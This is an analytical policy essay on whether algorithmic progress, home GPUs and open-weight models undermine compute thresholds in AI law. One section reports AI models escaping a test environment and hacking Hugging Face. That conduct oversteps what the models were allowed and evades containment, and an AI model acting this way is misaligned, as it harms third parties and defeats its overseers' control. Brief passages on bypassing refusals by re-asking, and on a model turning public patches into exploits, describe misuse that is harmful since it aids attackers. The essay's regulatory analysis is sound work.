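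In posts quoted by Fortune (2026), Karpathy says he expects laboratories to use a swarm of agents that tunes small models and promotes the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales". He concedes that this is "a lot more complex at scale", since the software for a frontier model is far longer than autoresearch's 630 lines, but calls the remaining work "just engineering". The history of Muon supports this plan but also shows how much engineering it can involve.

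*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) tests a simpler kind of transfer, from short training runs to longer ones. Agents searched for better training programs using 10-minute runs, and the researchers then retrained some of the winners for an hour. One winner took 30 minutes to reach a score that the standard program reached in about 46, a speedup of 1.5 times. It stayed ahead from the 15th minute to the 46th. The researchers call the transfer "substantial but not indefinite". The result suggests that a short test can reward more than a fast start, but a sixfold increase in training time is tiny compared with the gap between these runs and a frontier run.

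In other experiments, the findings reversed. The agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied first designed an image-recognition model with 5.8 million parameters, then one with 22 million for a harder set of images. Mixup, a technique that blends training images together, lowered the first model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points but raised the second's by 0.77. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident answers, also went from harmful to helpful. The agent applied its old conclusions to the second model and didn't check them until a human told it to. The new images came in 100 categories instead of 10, which probably explains the reversals better than the model's size does. A frontier developer using a hobbyist's findings would face the same difficulty, because its data also differ from the hobbyist's.

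Improvements to training data are even harder to test on small models. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to search for good selections of fine-tuning examples, then tested seven of them on a 7-billion-parameter model. Selections that did well on the small model mostly did well on the large one, but their ranking changed. The third-best fell to fifth on the large model, and the fourth-best came within 0.2 points of that model's top score. Pre-training data pose a further problem, because loss is a reliable guide to capability only when the models being compared were trained on the same text.

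### What it costs to check

A hobbyist can predict the effect of making a model larger better than most published work suggests, but only for a limited increase in size. Lourie and colleagues found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law, which other researchers had missed because they tried too few settings. The law was not clearly visible with 16 combinations of settings at each size, but it was accurate with 256. Lourie and colleagues then used small models to compare two places to put normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a model within a manageable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle which placement was better.

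The comparison took about 1,500 runs on models with up to 134 million parameters, which together used as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model. If each model trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, the study would take an RTX 5090 about 19 days. The comparison favoured the design that the field had chosen.

Even so, the answer depended on judgement. When the researchers gave each design its own value of E, the curves predicted that the losing design would eventually win in very large models. They rejected this prediction because small models give almost no information about E, and estimates from different samples of runs varied widely. Their curves accurately predicted results across a roughly tenfold increase in scale. A hobbyist who can reach 10^20 FLOP would have to extrapolate across a factor of 100,000 to reach the European threshold.

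Companies also extrapolate to much larger models, but from larger test runs. Before training Kimi K2, Moonshot tested whether to double the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that look back at earlier text. Each test run used between 1.2 × 10^20 and 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used in the final run. Doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent and would have made the finished model need much more compute to process long documents, so Moonshot decided against it. An RTX 5090 could have completed any one of those test runs in between four days and a month. But Moonshot could also run a series of much larger trials, one of which exposed the problem that QK-Clip solved.

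A hobbyist cannot run such trials, but they are cheap for a firm that plans to train a model just below the European threshold. Even a test at 10^23 FLOP costs about 1 per cent as much as the final run. The firm would also need engineers to diagnose failures and would have to pay for tests of methods that turned out to be useless. It can skip most of that work with Muon because Moonshot published the corrections.

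## How fast the compute behind a given capability falls

Several years of better methods can decide whether a model ends up above or below a compute threshold, though a single method such as Muon rarely does. A regulator therefore needs to know how quickly the effects of these methods add up. Published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to Barnett in *The Closing Window*. Over two years, that compounds to a reduction of between 9-fold and 3,600-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. In 2024, about 1,000 would have been enough at the threefold rate, and three at the sixtyfold rate.

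### The threefold estimate

The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which is also the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. Ho's team collected published test results for language models and fitted a scaling law that includes the date. In simplified form, it is:

L(C, t) = E + A × (C × r^t)^(−α)

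A model trained with compute C, t years after the start of the data, reaches the loss that would have taken r^t times as much compute at the start, where r is the yearly rate of progress. The estimate of r was 2.83, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months. At a tenfold yearly rate it would halve every three and a half months, and at a sixtyfold rate every two months.

Much of the policy literature repeats this one estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes its threefold rate from it, and the range of two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also rests on a single study from 2024. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

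The formula can't easily separate the effects of better methods and more compute, because both increased steadily over the same years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute, so compute growth at that pace would increase the advantage by half or more each year even without new discoveries. A formula with a single yearly rate counts that increase as new progress. If compute stopped growing, the measured rate would probably fall.

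### Why other estimates are higher

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Governments care more about what a finished model can do, and developers have found ways to improve that without reducing pre-training loss. Researchers can capture those improvements by comparing benchmark scores instead. Aaron Scher did this in 2025, estimating how much less compute later models use to match a score that an earlier model has already reached. His estimate is at the top of Barnett's range. Barnett also cites 2026 work by Ho.

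*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. It puts models on a common capability scale and sorts them into narrow bands. In each band, it starts with the first model whose training compute is known, then finds later models that used less compute than any before them. The reduction in compute, divided over the time between releases, gives a yearly rate.

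Small errors can have a large effect on this rate. If two models came out six months apart and the estimate of one model's compute is wrong by a factor of two, the yearly rate is wrong by a factor of four. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that a careless analysis could turn a fivefold difference in compute over a single month into a yearly rate of 5^12, or about 240 million.

The researchers also measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed amount of compute, by comparing models whose compute differed by a factor of no more than about 1.4. The increases ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their scale, with a median of about 0.4. This range could represent very different reductions in the compute needed for a given capability. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute added 0.4 units, then a gain of 0.1 units would equal a 1.8-fold reduction and a gain of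 1.6 units would equal a 10,000-fold reduction.

Benchmark comparisons may also count gains that don't really come from better methods. Developers sometimes tune a model to the tests, which makes it look more capable for its compute than it is. A small model trained on a stronger model's outputs also looks extremely efficient if the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. The small model's developer does save compute, but only because someone has already trained the stronger one.

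The threefold and sixtyfold figures therefore suit different questions. The rate based on benchmarks is more relevant to a legislator who wants to know how soon models that use less compute will match today's best ones by any means. The lower rate is a better guide for a hobbyist training from scratch, without a stronger model to learn from, and even that rate may be too high.

### From 10^26 FLOP to one gaming card

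The times given so far for an RTX 5090 are based on about 10^22 FLOP a year, a generous figure because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic. A more cautious assumption for ordinary training is a peak of 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 40 per cent utilisation, or about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP a year. At that rate, the card would take about 4,000 years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP and about 40,000 years to complete one of 10^26.

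Methods would have to become 40,000 times as efficient for one card to do in a year what now takes 10^26 FLOP. If they improve by a factor of r each year, this will take ln(40,000) / ln(r) years. The last column of the table assumes that the hobbyist also buys a new card every year for the same price, and that each card is 1.3 times as fast as the one before, which matches the general hardware trend.

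| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait, starting from 10^25 FLOP | Wait, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Wait from 10^26 FLOP with a new card each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.5 years | 9.6 years | 7.8 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 60-fold | 2.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.4 years |

The choice of card affects the wait much less than the rate does. Using the faster 8-bit figure shortens the wait by about 15 months at the threefold rate and by four months at the sixtyfold rate. Starting from 10^25 instead of 10^26 shortens it by about two years at most.

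These dates describe when a card could match a fixed level of capability, which leading developers would have far surpassed by then. The dates matter for governance if a model at today's 10^26 level is dangerous in itself, or if a later, larger model turns out to be dangerous, in which case the same countdown would start from that model.

### Why those dates may be wrong

The table is calculated as if every gain works as well in a home run as in a data centre, but past gains were much larger in big runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 10^16 FLOP was perhaps 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would take nearly 40 years to fall from 10^26 FLOP to what the card can do in a year. A year's work on the card is far more than 10^16 FLOP, so the true rate for home training is probably higher.

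The NanoGPT speedrun gives a faster rate for small models. Contestants cut the training time 31-fold in roughly two years, or five- to sixfold a year. But some of that speedup came from software that uses the chips more fully, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. The contestants were also improving one small model for one target, so they could use shortcuts that would not work for a general model.

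Model size is another obstacle. On the usual rule of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 4.6 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens, while 10^26 FLOP is enough for a model with about 900 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether the small model could match the large one with a two-hundredth of the parameters. Broad factual knowledge seems especially hard to compress, while a narrow skill such as finding flaws in software might need fewer parameters. Even the small model would be hard to train on the card, which has 32 GB of memory, because ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or more than 70 GB in total.

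A hobbyist would also need data that a laboratory spends heavily to produce. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program or another model grades them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that this training requires a lot of high-quality material, which developers need time to design and collect. A better training algorithm doesn't supply that material. A hobbyist could generate some of it with an open-weight model, but would then already have a capable model and less reason to train a new one.

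The rate could also change. Sustaining a sixtyfold rate for two and a half years would require repeating, several times, gains that may have come from a single advance such as the arrival of reasoning models. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before suggests progress may be speeding up. If methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the 9.6-year wait would fall to 4.8 years.

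It therefore seems very unlikely that within three years anyone will train a model at home that matches today's 10^26 FLOP models. That is harder to rule out for the 2030s, although the memory and data problems would also have to be solved.

### Laboratory models below the American threshold

Large laboratories can get below a threshold with less than a 40,000-fold gain. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and credited better algorithms with much of the improvement. A Claude model trained with less compute than that is not a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, even if it is one of the most capable on the market. Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer if it has trained any model above the threshold.

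Regulators cannot independently check this, but it fits the public evidence. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 FLOP for 2026 and about 30 by 2027. Its conservative scenario, in which investment stalled, still gave about ten by 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were at least three. Secrecy may explain some of the difference. But the projection also assumed that the compute of the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that other models would follow in the usual proportions, and McCandlish's account suggests that many leading models did not follow.

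This pattern began before 2026. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times its compute. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so three times as much is still well below 10^26. Models of that size do exceed the European threshold of 10^25, and the main attraction of proposals for an American threshold at the same level is that it would cover them.

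A company may train a smaller model without trying to avoid the law, because smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of customers and faster to improve. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 below GPT-4.5's training compute because competitors were pressing it to release something soon, and it didn't have time to test the new post-training methods on a larger model. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments, but no threshold counts experiments.

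California's lawmakers expected the definition to age. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must reassess it every year, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). The department then sends its recommendations to the legislature, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it drops by two-thirds between reviews; if it falls tenfold, it drops by nine-tenths, which is as large as the gap between California's threshold and Europe's.

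### What post-training does to the count

Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques reduced the pre-training compute needed for the same performance about tenfold, but warns that this estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

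In its example, a developer would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer can achieve the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The same proportional reduction in compute would take a model from 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, to about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European one.

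The laws count post-training compute. California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "material modifications", according to Davis Polk. But a total counts every operation equally. In Epoch AI's example, tripling the post-training compute adds only 2 per cent to the total but is at least as useful as tripling the pre-training compute. A regulator who sees the total rise from 1.00 to 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP would have no reason to suspect a large jump in capability.

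This loophole should shrink. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and each further tripling would then take a lot of compute. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to keep getting these gains with little compute for just over a year from September 2025, and training compute to start rising again. If McCandlish is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models had not yet passed 10^26 FLOP. Even if training compute does rise again, smaller developers can still use the tenfold reduction.

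Synthetic data makes a model's total training compute harder to define. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. The European rules count the compute used to generate the material. If they also counted the compute used to train the large model, almost any model trained on its outputs would exceed the threshold, including many harmless ones.

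### Compute used after training

Developers and users can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work with copies of itself. This takes inference compute, the compute used to run a model, which training compute totals exclude.

The compute a user applies to a problem is tiny compared with the compute used in training. Kimi K2 uses about 6 × 10^16 FLOP to produce a million tokens of reasoning, at the standard estimate of two operations per active parameter for each token. That is about a fifty-millionth of what Moonshot used to train it. Using a hundred times as much on one problem would not change the total that counts toward the legal threshold, because regulators apply the threshold to the developer's training run, before anyone knows how much compute a user will apply.

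Barnett writes that under a treaty that caps training, governments would have to monitor inference (running models) as well as training if longer reasoning made a permitted model dangerous. Monitoring inference is much harder, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Barnett adds that the problem is more manageable if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, since only large clusters could then supply it, and the treaty would already have inspectors there.

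Consumer hardware is more useful for inference than for training from scratch. A gaming card can run an open-weight model overnight on a single hard problem, so its owner can gain capability without discovering a new method. A lower training threshold would affect that gain only if it had changed which models companies released.

### The Hugging Face incident

California's AI law, SB 53, has already failed to cover a serious incident. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered none of the law's disclosure or enforcement rules, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those did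 not trigger the law either.

The public explanations for why SB 53 didn't cover the hack point to parts of the law other than its 10^26 compute threshold, though that threshold alone would have excluded the two models if they had used less compute than that. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", a phrase that more naturally describes how serious an incident must be than how much compute a model used. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier SB 1047 instead, but that bill used the same compute threshold.

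OpenAI's proposed amendment also keeps the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so a model trained with less would still not be a frontier model and would remain outside the law. The amendment would extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and would require developers to watch for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

California's government went further in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies. Testing during development would address the gap that OpenAI identified. Standards for all companies could also cover models below the compute threshold, depending on how the legislature wrote them.

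The incident is therefore better evidence that the reporting rule was badly drawn than that algorithmic progress made a threshold ineffective. A lower threshold would not have made the hack reportable if the law still excluded it because it wasn't serious enough or happened during testing. The incident also involved OpenAI, one of the companies legislators most clearly meant to regulate, rather than a small developer or home hardware.

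### Why it matters who gets below the threshold

Barnett distinguishes two ways better methods weaken compute-based rules. Developers may become able to train a dangerous model in a monitored data centre with less compute than the threshold, so governments have to lower the threshold. Or they may become able to train one on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and eventually on a single consumer card.

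Laboratories are already causing the milder problem. They can get a twofold to tenfold gain from post-training alone, which is enough to take a model from just above 10^26 FLOP to below it. But they are large companies with known offices and published products, so a legislature can still regulate them by lowering the threshold or by writing a rule that applies to them by name, revenue or test results.

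If a hobbyist could train a dangerous model at home, none of those remedies would help much. A threshold that covered a year's work on one gaming card would be about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the level at which even the strict treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues begins to require approval. Enforcing that threshold would mean monitoring personal computers. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because governments cannot make people forget a published method.

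That outcome is still a factor of 40,000 away, and home research is contributing very little toward it. Making up the whole factor would take more than 90 gains the size of the one Karpathy's agent found, all independent and all effective in large models. The faster methods improve in general, the less each such gain matters. Karpathy's is worth five weeks of progress if methods improve threefold a year, two and a half weeks if they improve tenfold, and ten days if they improve sixtyfold.

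## Who gains when an improvement is published

When a hobbyist publishes a training method, laboratories with a hundred thousand times as much compute can use it too. Premise 3 is that such improvements let someone below the threshold reach a capability of concern, so it matters who can do most with a new method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) offers a simple model of who gains from such improvements.

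### The access effect and the performance effect

The model starts from the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Cheaper chips and better methods both contributed, and Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences:

- The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more people can reach it.
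- The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so everyone who was already training models can train better ones.

In the extended version of their paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. A better training method raises f_a for every developer, regardless of how much they spend.

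Suppose somebody publishes a method with a compute multiplier of 10, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. A hobbyist has 10^21 FLOP, roughly five months' work for one RTX 5090 on cautious assumptions, and a laboratory has 10^26. The hobbyist can now train a model that used to take 10^22 FLOP, and the laboratory can train one that would have taken 10^27. Under the scaling law used earlier, the hobbyist's loss falls from 2.29 to 2.12 and the laboratory's from 1.80 to 1.77. The hobbyist's model improves more by that measure, but it is still much worse than the laboratory's model was before publication.

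Suppose a dangerous capability appears in models whose training is equivalent to 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. The table also includes a firm that keeps its runs just below the European threshold. Its figures are calculated as if nobody changes their spending and the gains apply fully at every size.

| Developer | Actual training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent after a 10× gain | Equivalent after a 100× gain | Wait for the capability at 3× a year |
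|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 12 years |
| Firm below the European threshold | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 | 3.7 years |
| Laboratory | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 | 1.5 years |

The laboratory gets the capability first, and the firm gets it about two years later without crossing the threshold. The hobbyist is still short by a factor of 5,000 even after a hundredfold gain. So premise 3 is plausible for the firm but will remain false for the hobbyist for a long time. A real home discovery would also be far smaller than tenfold, since the improvements Karpathy's agent found had a multiplier of 1.12.

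Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions probably understate the laboratory's lead, since large developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. But laboratories don't always use a better method to train a stronger model. In *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, Epoch AI expects cheaper training to increase spending, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to McCandlish.

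The lead also shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a laboratory gains almost nothing from improving further, and everyone else catches up. Some harmful tasks probably have a ceiling too, as with fraudulent emails, where a more capable model adds little once an existing one can write a convincing message.

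### When a lead gives no protection

A laboratory's lead is measured against its competitors, but the danger a model poses may not depend on how it compares with other models. Unless defences had improved, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be as dangerous two years later as on the day it was trained, even if laboratories had much stronger models by then.

Pilz and colleagues don't dispute this. They value the lead because it gives society a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. A laboratory could use its stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. It could also run many more copies of its model than an attacker could. Governments could use the time to control physical inputs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

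The time is more useful in some fields than in others. A better protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues accept that if a capability lets individuals do great harm and no defence works, oversight of large clusters may also be inadequate, and governments may have to stop some research altogether.

They also note an exception to the rule that large developers reach new capabilities first. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. An RTX 5090 could do that much computation in about two weeks, although it might not have enough memory. Specialised biological models could therefore become dangerous far below any of the general compute thresholds, whether or not hobbyists develop new methods.

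Software is the most favourable case for defenders because they can repair a flaw once they know about it, but the repair only protects users who install it. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Defenders had already found these flaws, and publishing the fixes showed attackers where they were.

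The same models can help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos, an AI safety researcher, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos's argument is stronger for organisations that are slow to update their software, which include many of the most important ones.

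### Getting a capable model without training one

The model's third assumption, that people can use only what they train, is false because anyone can download an open-weight model. Pilz and colleagues say that releasing a model's parameters immediately and irreversibly spreads its capabilities. The top open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

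The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. These figures may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers could not have trained on.

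The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks. One network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. On the short tasks, it matched models four months older. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

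The lag may no longer be shrinking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. On any of these estimates, defenders have less than a year, compared with the 12 years the hobbyist in the table would wait for better training methods.

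GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, too many to fit in a gaming card's memory. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 400 GB, which fits on eight H100s. Renting all eight costs $16 an hour at Clark's prices, and hosted versions are cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. The main advantage of owning the hardware is privacy.

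### Fine-tuning and distillation

Somebody who has downloaded a model can also fine-tune it, either to specialise it or to remove its safeguards. AISI notes that training a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse. AISI did not need to fine-tune DeepSeek V4-Pro to get past its occasional refusals, because asking again was enough.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for laboratories with little compute to catch up: copying published innovations, finding new ones faster than their rivals, and distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Qwen2.5 32B, released in September 2024, scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. By the end of January 2025, further training had raised that to 59.6 per cent in s1-32B, a version from Stanford and other institutions, and to 62 per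 cent in DeepSeek's distilled version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best closed models of October 2024, had scored 60 per cent.

This kind of training is cheap. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, or $130 at Clark's prices. Generating those tokens with a model the size of Kimi K2 takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or another $45. The actual cost would be several times higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train and some attempts fail, but still within a hobbyist's budget. These figures are calculations, not what Stanford or DeepSeek paid.

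The gains were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, than on the science tests. DeepSeek's distilled version scored 74 on MMLU-Pro, against 70 for the original. Extra training on worked solutions seems to improve a model's reasoning more than its knowledge. It also requires a good model to start from and another to learn from, both trained by somebody else with far more compute.

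### How far one gaming card trails the frontier

Most of the strongest open models need several data-centre chips, so a person who relies on one gaming card is further behind. The six-to-twelve-month lag that Epoch AI reported in August 2025 is an average over four measures. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index of tests, just over seven months on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The longer lag on LM Arena fits Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small models to the tests.

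Epoch AI calculated that an RTX 5090 can hold a model with about 40 billion parameters compressed to four bits each, assuming short texts of about 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models often produce 20,000 tokens, and the memory needed to store a record of them lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion parameters.

The lag is similar for models from 2026. In February, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which fits on the card. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released 11 months earlier. The best closed model that month scored 156.6. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the gap of about 12 points equals ten months of progress. The margin of error on the small model's score could shift that estimate by several months either way.

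Small models then improved quickly. In April 2026, the best model with fewer than 32 billion parameters scored 42 on another index, run by Artificial Analysis, compared with 51 for the best open model of any size and 57 for the best closed ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By August, Qwen 3.8 27B had reached 52, one point behind GLM-5.2, which is 28 times larger (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). It still scored below closed models released in February and March, so the lag was at least five months. The comparison is approximate because Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index. Newer small models, including Qwen4 35B A3B, have passed Qwen 3.8 (Artificial Analysis, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*).

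Results in everyday use are less impressive. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running earlier Qwen models of this size at a small software company. They were useful enough to pay for a professional graphics card in two or three months, but Ellis could not trust them to work unsupervised. They sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made up facts, most often when Ellis compressed a model enough to fit on a consumer card. An attacker who needs a model to carry out dozens of steps in a row would have the same trouble.

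The memory limit is also loosening. In December 2026, the company Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, on a single RTX 4090 by keeping most of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, according to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026). Epoch AI had left this technique out of its estimate because it usually makes a model much slower. The slowdown is a serious drawback for a chatbot, but matters less to somebody willing to leave a computer running for a week.

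### Home research or released models?

A released model is worth far more to an individual than any training method that hobbyists have found. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. The hobbyist in the earlier example can download it and get a model trained with 5,800 times as much compute as five months of training at home would provide. Closing that gap through better training methods would take 76 improvements the size of the one Karpathy's agent found.

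Release also does more to undermine the thresholds, partly because the open models are often below them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. None reaches the European threshold, let alone the American one. Kimi K2.5 still scores slightly higher than Grok 4, a closed model from six months earlier that may have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 86 times as much. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

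Some harms don't require even that much. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines campaigns that harm society using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and finds that these campaigns take relatively little compute. This is a problem for safety rules designed around compute-intensive models.

Home research can still make released models more dangerous. Hobbyists are well placed to improve compression, fine-tuning and ways of running large models on small machines, because they can test these methods on their own hardware. They can also influence new models, as Muon's inventors did when Moonshot used their optimizer to train Kimi K2, an open-weight model. This kind of adoption is the most realistic way for a discovery on a small machine to give individuals a stronger model, but it depends on a company with a large cluster that releases its models openly.

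The laws cover little of what happens after a release. The American and European rules both count fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but fine-tuning on a billion tokens, as in the example above, would add less than 0.01 per cent to Kimi K2.5's total. If the original model is below the threshold, practically every version hobbyists make from it will be too.

If the original model is above the threshold, a literal count puts its copies above it too, but an individual has far less than the $500 million in revenue that triggers the strictest American duties. New York's former rule for distilled models would not have covered a model this cheap. Even the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would allow about 500 times as much further training on an older model as the example uses. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities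 doesn't cover open models.

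## Pooling many personal machines

One gaming card is too slow to train a dangerous model, but its owner can team up with others. In pooled search, each machine runs its own small experiments and shares the results, so the group tests more ideas. In pooled training, the machines work on one model together, so the group can train a larger model than any member could alone. Pooled search could strengthen premise 1, that home experiments find real improvements. Pooled training would matter more because it could ease the compute shortage that keeps premise 3 false for hobbyists.

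### Sharing experiments

Search divides easily among machines because no experiment has to wait for another. An agent only has to send the others a score and its edited training file, and any home connection can carry 630 lines of code in a moment. Karpathy suggested sharing the search this way within days of releasing autoresearch. According to posts quoted by Fortune, he wanted to imitate a research community instead of one PhD student. *Auto-research*, by the blogger adlrocha, quotes him describing the model as "SETI@home style", after the project in which volunteers' computers searched radio signals for signs of alien life.

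Volunteers soon started autoresearch@home. According to its launch post on Hacker News, each agent takes the group's best training file so far, tests a change on its owner's GPU and publishes the result, good or bad. The project grew from 13 agents to more than 80 in four days and ran over 2,300 experiments, according to a second-hand summary on BestHub, a site that republishes technical articles.

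The volunteers ran 2,300 experiments in four days, only about as many as two cards running nonstop would complete. One card can finish 12 five-minute experiments an hour, or about 2,300 in eight days. SkyPilot's single agent, with 16 rented GPUs, ran experiments nearly five times as fast as the volunteers. The volunteers had plenty of ideas, since one agent produced 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested.

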